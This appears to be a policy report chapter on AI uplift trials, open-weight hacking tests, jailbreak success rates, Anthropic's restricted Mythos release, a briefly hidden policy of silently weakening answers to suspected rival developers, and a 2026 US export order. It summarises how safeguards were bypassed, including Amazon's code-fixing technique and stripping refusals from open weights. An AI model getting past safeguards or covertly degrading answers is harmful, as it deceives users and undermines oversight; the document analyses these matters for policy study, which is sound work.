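Uplift is how much better someone does a task with an AI model than without it, and the cleanest way to measure it is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone.

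The models made no significant difference. Four people with AI (about 5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight handicap) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

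This is good evidence that a leading model of mid-2025 did not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It also suggests that restricting such models to prevent that harm would have achieved little. But it doesn't cover people with some training, who may get stuck in fewer places and gain more from good advice.

The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of that time, score about 147 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores almost 152 in the table Edwards and Emberson published in May, so nobody can now restrict access to that general level of ability. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest closed models, has scored 174. That is about 27 points above o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a big difference on an index where the average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points. A model that much stronger might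 give novices real help, or the difficulty might still lie in handling cells and equipment. A new trial could settle this and would be far more useful than another set of written biology questions.

### What open models can do in an attack

Hacking is easier to test, because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks autonomously once somebody had directed it to do so and given it a way in. A well-run company would be a harder target, because the test network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in on purpose.

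The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

These tests measure what a model can do, which is not quite the same as uplift. If a novice could never have attacked the network alone, nearly all of the model's success is uplift. An expert who would have succeeded anyway saves only the 20 hours. A criminal who already uses another model gains only the difference between the two models, which none of these tests measures.

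Real attacks would be better evidence, but they are hard to count. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence of safety because a month is a short time, victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and the developer has no logs from private copies.

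### How well safeguards hold

Closed models also have dangerous abilities, so the harm that open access adds depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. In a widely quoted 2025 comparison, CAISI tested DeepSeek and American models with a common jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

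Newer results are more mixed. CAISI sent 30 plainly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, first directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to develop exploits step by step, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it never refused in ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The biology test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't measure uplift.

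Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. These figures and the 94% from 2025 don't show a trend, because the models, requests and methods all differ. Anthropic was also comparing a competitor's product with its own.

A more basic problem with comparing refusal rates is that an open model is less protected than a closed model with the same score, even if it refuses every request in a prompt test. Most people can attack a closed model's safeguards only by prompting, and the company can watch for attempts and close accounts. But anyone with a copy of an open model can remove the refusals altogether. CAISI therefore treats its results for open models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

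When CAISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, it switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as separate filters, to find the most those models could do. Criminals normally have to use the public versions, with the filters on. The strongest model they can actually use for an attack may therefore be an open one, even though it is months behind. A new open release can then add much more to what criminals can do than to what everyone else can do.

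### Removing an ability from everyone

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model's weights. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33% on the same test.

Moonshot's removal worked only partly. Without it, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over the old one, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect was probably limited because hacking draws on general skill at programming and at working through long problems, which no developer wants to remove. The released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, so the cut would do little to reassure someone who thought the predecessor was already too dangerous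 to publish.

Moonshot limited what the model can do but let anyone download it without proving their identity, nationality or good intentions. The limit stays with the weights, and removing the model's refusals doesn't lift it, though a group with the right data and enough compute could still teach the model what it had not learned.

Removing knowledge from a model also hurts defenders, because a hospital's security team gets the same weakened model as a ransomware gang. Removal makes more sense where attackers need the knowledge far more than defenders do, as may be true of some knowledge about biological weapons. This policy excludes no one, but Moonshot alone decided what to remove, and nobody outside the company could appeal before the release.

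### How much time a lag buys

The protection a restriction gives depends on more than the lag. Suppose a developer gives a new hacking model only to trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An equally capable open model appears L months later, and the defenders need D months to repair the weaknesses the model can find.

If the developer had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have used the model for D months before the repairs were finished. With the restriction, they have it only from month L to month D, or not at all if the repairs are finished first. The restriction therefore saves

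D − max(0, D − L) = min(L, D),

which is the smaller of the two numbers. The table below takes L as five months, roughly the time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3. The repair times are invented.

| What needs repair (D is invented) | D | Months exposed if published at once | Months exposed with the restriction | Months saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A browser that updates itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
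| Office software that customers update by hand | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A hospital network with old equipment | 18 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Defences against a new kind of pathogen | 60 | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The last four months of the restriction give the browser no extra protection, while legitimate users still go without the model. A developer worried only about browsers should publish after a month. Every extra month of lag would help the hospital, but the developer can't choose how long the lag lasts, because it ends when another company publishes an equally good model.

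These savings are upper limits. They assume that defenders start work on the first day and that no attacker steals the model, gets past its safeguards or builds an equivalent in secret. They also assume that the people who need to make repairs are among the trusted users given early access. If the hospital gets access only when the open model comes out, it still faces 18 months of exposure, starting five months later.

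The disagreement over how to measure the lag matters only for repairs that take between about two and ten months. If a repair takes six months, for example, a restriction gives full protection if the lag is seven months, but leaves attackers three months if the lag is three. A one-month repair would be finished in time under even the shortest published estimate, while a two-year repair would leave a long period of exposure under all of them.

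Estimating how much harm a delay prevents also requires knowing how much harm open access would add each month. The five months saved for the hospital would prevent ten serious attacks if open access added two a month, to use an invented figure, but none if it added no attacks. Nobody has measured this rate for any recent model, and it can't be worked out from test scores.

Repair times are also poorly known. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, arguing that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that fast. They may both be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has a far shorter repair time (D) than most hospitals.

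Repairs can also help attackers. When the makers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the fix is often public before users receive the update, and a careful reader can work out the flaw from it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. The open model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. For flaws like these, D runs until users have installed the update, and L is already zero because a good enough open model is available. Keeping a stronger model closed can stop attackers from using it to discover new flaws, but it doesn't protect users during the days or weeks between a published fix and the update containing it.

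## Restricted release by a developer, from Mythos to limits on competitors

Restricting a model's release provides useful time only if the people who have repairs to make can use the model during that period. Anthropic itself chose those people for Claude Mythos Preview. It began in April 2026 with a private list of partners, and by October it had published rules for security workers to apply for access. Between those dates, it adopted a limit on rival developers that the affected users couldn't see, then ended the secrecy within two days.

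### The first fifty partners

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it had no plans to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and models like it would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

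Anthropic gave defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

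Starting with these companies made sense because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic did not explain how it had chosen among the many organisations that fit its description. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme, but the announcement included no way for a hospital, a small security firm or a foreign government to request the model.

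The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. How they did it remains unclear. If they used Anthropic's hosted service and did not copy the weights, the company could at least revoke their access, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA leak.

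### What the defenders found and fixed

Firefox is the best-documented success. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's statement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The difference can't be attributed to the model alone, because Mozilla may have put more work into the later scan, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models. Still, a browser with a professional security team had hundreds of undiscovered flaws, and an attacker with the same model could have looked for them too.

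Anthropic published wider results on 22 May in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Most of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who could not publish details of flaws that had not yet been fixed.

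Results for open-source software are easier to check. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Most of the flaws they reviewed were therefore real, but the model had often rated them too severely.

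Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), from early June, gives 97 fixes for 1,596 disclosed flaws, or about 6%. The true share was probably higher because some fixes go unannounced, and the usual 90-day period for repairs had not run out. Still, defenders were now clearly limited by how fast flaws could be fixed rather than found.

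This weakens the case that defenders needed Mythos. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing software they controlled, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. For a project with two volunteers and a long list of known flaws, another volunteer might help more than a better scanner. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it pays in credits for Claude, which can draft patches that maintainers still have to find time to review.

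### The White House objects to a longer list

Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. According to The Next Web, the White House told the company at the end of April that it opposed the plan. Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency, which does both electronic spying and cyber defence, was among the users.

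Anthropic denied the second point. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, a spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about additional parties. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, but does not explain what settled the disagreement.

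The two objections deserve different treatment. Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict a hacking model, and a government may know things about an applicant that a company doesn't. The objection about computing power is a claim to priority access for the government. If it had prevailed, a company that writes software for hospitals might have gone without the model so that a spy agency could use it faster. The organisations on Anthropic's list had no chance to argue their case on either objection and, like the public, had to rely on press reports citing an anonymous official.

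The June group was broader than the April one, covering more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also came closer to stating a criterion, estimating that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such tools, far more than the 200 included so far.

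### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains how the safeguards work. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier detects one, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it happened with most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biochemist would have met the restriction far more often than a novelist, who might never have noticed it.

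Anthropic planned to let a small number of biologists use the model without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still on. Vetting users this way lets the company lift only the safeguard that interferes with someone's work, while everyone gets the same model for most purposes.

Outside testers had some success against the safeguards. A bounty programme ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, which would make a model act as if its safeguards were absent, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Classifiers also do not prevent theft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concedes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

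Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. The work had taken months, so the short interval doesn't prove that Anthropic rushed. But it had not published a threshold that outsiders could use to check the decision. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed paperwork to sell shares to the public.

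As a condition of general release, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log all employee access to the data and not to train models on it. Keeping the traffic is a reasonable way to catch hackers, but it also creates a record that dissidents would want to avoid.

### Limits that competitors could not see

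Fable 5's original system card also described a restriction on people building frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. If a request seemed aimed at frontier model development, such as building systems for large training runs or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. To do this, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

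Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

Researchers reacted within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters were frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. He objects to making a model less intelligent without telling the user, and asks why Anthropic did not use a visible classifier for AI research too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told his followers that the policy greatly helped the argument that AI safety is hype meant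 to justify monopoly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts Anthropic's right to keep competitors from using its model in this way but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about hacking do. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it ship the model quickly with very few false alarms, but it now thought this was "the wrong tradeoff".

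The technical argument has some merit, but it doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 received 10 million requests a day. A limit on 0.03% of them would affect 3,000. If the classifier were wrong about a tenth of those, 300 legitimate requests a day would get worse answers. A researcher who wasn't told that an answer had been deliberately weakened might wrongly conclude that an idea doesn't work. A notice would let users complain, rephrase the question or go to another supplier, and their complaints would help Anthropic estimate the classifier's error rate.

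The episode also gives some evidence that public anger can check a developer. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, and it reversed course within two days after outsiders read the document and reacted angrily, without any regulator or court taking part. This worked only because of the disclosure. A company that said nothing about such a limit could have kept it much longer, since a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one.

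Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison wanted it dropped altogether. Howard, the fast.ai co-founder who opposed licensing, argued that Anthropic lets its own staff use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else's use of it, so the frontier still advances and the imbalance of power grows. A notice doesn't address that criticism. The arrangement is a mild form of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues.

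How mild the restriction is depends on how much the model speeds up AI research. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. On that evidence, rivals lost little more than a useful assistant in June. The same rule would matter far more if the model could do most of the research, but Anthropic would then also have its strongest safety reason for keeping it.

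### From private lists to published rules

In August, Anthropic found a way to spread the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving more people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run the model in the background and return only a fixed kind of result, such as a list of suggested patches. Users can't write prompts for Mythos, so they can't ask it for an attack. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could immediately use one such tool to scan code they own. But a defender facing an unfamiliar attack may need to ask a question that nobody designed a tool for.

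The bigger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its scheme for vetting security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
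| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The requirements are specific enough that a firm Anthropic turns down can work out what it lacks, which nobody left off the April list could do. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also meet security requirements such as background checks.

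A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but only to Anthropic. The programme's rules mention no appeal to an independent body. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Defenders also need to apply before they are attacked. Hugging Face's attackers moved through its systems over a weekend in July, so even a two-day decision could have come too late.

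OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in it and then applied to Anthropic's programme, calls the two similar. One user's impression is weak evidence of how either company treats applicants. But a second programme is useful because a tester whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI. It helps less if both ask for similar proof, since both might reject a capable amateur who lacks the right documents.

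### How each decision fares on the three-part test

| Decision | Who missed out | Published criteria | Notice and appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's partner list, April | Everyone but about 50 organisations | A general description of the partners | Public announcement, with no appeal |
| The White House's objection, April | About 70 organisations that Anthropic wanted to add | None | Press reports, with no appeal |
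| Anthropic's two tiers, 9 June | Ordinary users with questions about hacking or most biology and chemistry | Broad topics for Fable 5, but no full criteria for Mythos 5 | A notice each time, with no appeal procedure in the announcement |
| Anthropic's hidden limits, 9 June | People who seemed to be developing frontier models | A short description with examples | A passage in the system card, but no notice to the user |
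| Anthropic's verification programme, October | Applicants who can't supply the required proof, and users of the free plan | Detailed requirements for each tier | A decision by email, and a new application after seven days |

Anthropic's published criteria improved a great deal in six months, and its notice to users improved after the June protest. Options for appeal hardly changed, and no one in these cases could appeal a refusal to anyone outside the organization that issued it.

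### Whether the company should have been the one to choose

In April, Anthropic had no good alternative to restricting Mythos Preview. Releasing it to everyone would have given attackers access on the same day as Mozilla, while keeping it in-house might have left Firefox's flaws undiscovered until someone else's model found them. Somebody therefore had to choose who got access, and Anthropic could do so quickly because it knew what the model could do and many partners had already used it for several weeks before the announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) defended the restriction on the day it was announced.

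There was also no obvious public body to take over. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to do such work. The White House's intervention a few weeks later did not strengthen the case for leaving the choice to politicians, since the government was a customer with its own interest in the model and published no reasons.

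But an emergency justifies a private list only temporarily. By October Anthropic had written detailed criteria and was still judging every application itself, with the US government's help for the top tier. Although it could not create a public regulator, it could have asked a panel of outside security experts to hear appeals. This would have slowed the programme only slightly, since it already allows two weeks for a decision. Konwinski's complaint that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make" therefore applies more strongly to the October programme than to the April list.

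Anthropic had commercial reasons both for and against restricting Mythos Preview. Holding it back from the public for two months lost the company sales, but usage credits accustom security teams to its products, and a security company on the partner list gains an advantage over a competitor that isn't on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. None of this shows that Anthropic chose its partners for profit. Concern for safety and the pursuit of profit would both have led to the same limits on competitors, so nobody outside the company could tell which had mattered more.

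Foreign governments have the least say. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the US. People in other countries still benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, because they use the same software. But a foreign tax office or benefits agency may run custom software, which no American company will scan when securing its own products. A Japanese grid operator that wants the top tier today has to satisfy an American company, which reviews the application with the American government. Foreign users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as they did on 12 June, when the export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch.

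## The June 2026 export order and the Pentagon dispute

The US Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026. Less than five hours later, the government had cut off all users of Fable 5, one of the world's most capable models. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, logged that the model stopped answering an automated greeting at 9:59 pm.

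The export order was the year's second clash between the government and Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its model Claude. In June officials instead wanted the company to shut more people out. Together, the disputes show that a state can act through a company that controls access to AI and can also punish that company for limiting the state's own use.

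### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the US. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

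Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. With a few weeks' notice, the company could perhaps have verified its American business customers and let them keep their access.

The order was meant to protect American security, but it stopped automated work partway through tasks and led companies to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic* (2026). GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* reports that parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, which they had been using to look for weaknesses in the agency's own networks.

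### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce sends these fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions that Nvidia had received such letters as recently as 2025. This letter covered every foreign national, which no known earlier letter had done.

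Commerce cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks public information about the models' hacking abilities supports a fear of foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide ban that applies regardless of purpose.

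A more basic difficulty is that a user abroad who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that Commerce did not already have the power to regulate it.

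The order also covered foreigners inside the US, under a rule that treats releasing technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. Commerce might argue that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review cites a close parallel that counts against this argument, which is that the rule expressly excludes the machine-readable version of a program even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

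Rozenshtein, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, was more sympathetic to Commerce and thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of the model's answers might count if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But that theory covers only dangerous answers, so to justify cutting off foreigners who wanted help with a spreadsheet, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones.

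Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left the legal question unsettled. The law firm Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply beyond AI, to any company whose cloud software finds security flaws.

### What the bypass exposed

Commerce published neither the order nor its reasons, so the best account of the government's view comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable 5's guardrails. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a reluctant last resort. The partner was Amazon, which invests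 in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The Amazon researchers had used this technique to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

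Anthropic then gave other models the same problems. Several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small and cheap models. For these flaws, the bypass gave an attacker no advantage over tools already available.

Anthropic ran the test while its best product was switched off, so it had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. The test also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and a gap in a filter may let through more than its discoverer tried. But other evidence supports the result. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a security researcher who had read the findings and thought the testers were asking what any defender would ask. The Commerce Department, which issued the order, also houses CAISI, the government's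 testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the episode and found both extraordinarily strong.

Officials had to decide before most of this evidence existed. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's argument that if a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards. Amodei himself had written earlier that month that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says this made even excessive concern look reasonable. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also allows that the security concern may have been legitimate, and rejects the European suspicion that Washington was deliberately demonstrating a "kill switch"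 over its allies.

These arguments support a pause of a few days while someone checks the report, but they don't explain why the order lasted until the end of the month or why it applied to only one company. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the Secretary of Defense is now called), said the order proved that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which added to the impression of a grudge. According to CEPA, a think tank, American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so the government had also had an earlier chance to object.

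### The price of switching it back on

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again, allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Capacity put the number at about 100 agencies and companies. GovConWire notes that the department did not say how it chose them. Anthropic's foreign employees also got their access back. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

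By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic published no figure for this. These false alarms were the tradeoff for closing a gap that, on Anthropic's own evidence, had given attackers nothing new.

Anthropic also promised the government several things:

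- early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with the tests
- quick reports of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and copies of its threat reports before publication
- dedicated research teams and a "significant" amount of compute for government testing
- work with other companies towards a common voluntary standard.

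Much of what Anthropic committed to is sensible, and some of it continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Many critics of the industry want outside testing before release. But Anthropic made these commitments while the government controlled whether it could sell its best model, so it is hard to tell whether it offered them freely or made them to get the model back on the market. No law limits what officials may ask for next time.

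One useful outcome is a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score near zero on the first measure and probably high on the last, since it seems to have needed little more than a plain request. The government and Anthropic may have been focusing on different measures, and an agreed scale would have made that difference explicit. Still, officials have reason to want a role in drafting the standard, since the companies are writing it for their own products.

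The export order also changed how other developers behaved. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* says that the White House expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. That developer had not received an export order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The law did not go that far, but after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models in one evening, a developer would have been rash to release one without permission.

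### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists the signs of trust that followed, including a top-secret clearance for Anthropic's facilities after 18 months of vetting and an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

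In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, so some mass surveillance could be lawful.

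Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying in February that the department did not want mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed more about who could forbid these uses of AI than about whether the armed forces would pursue them.

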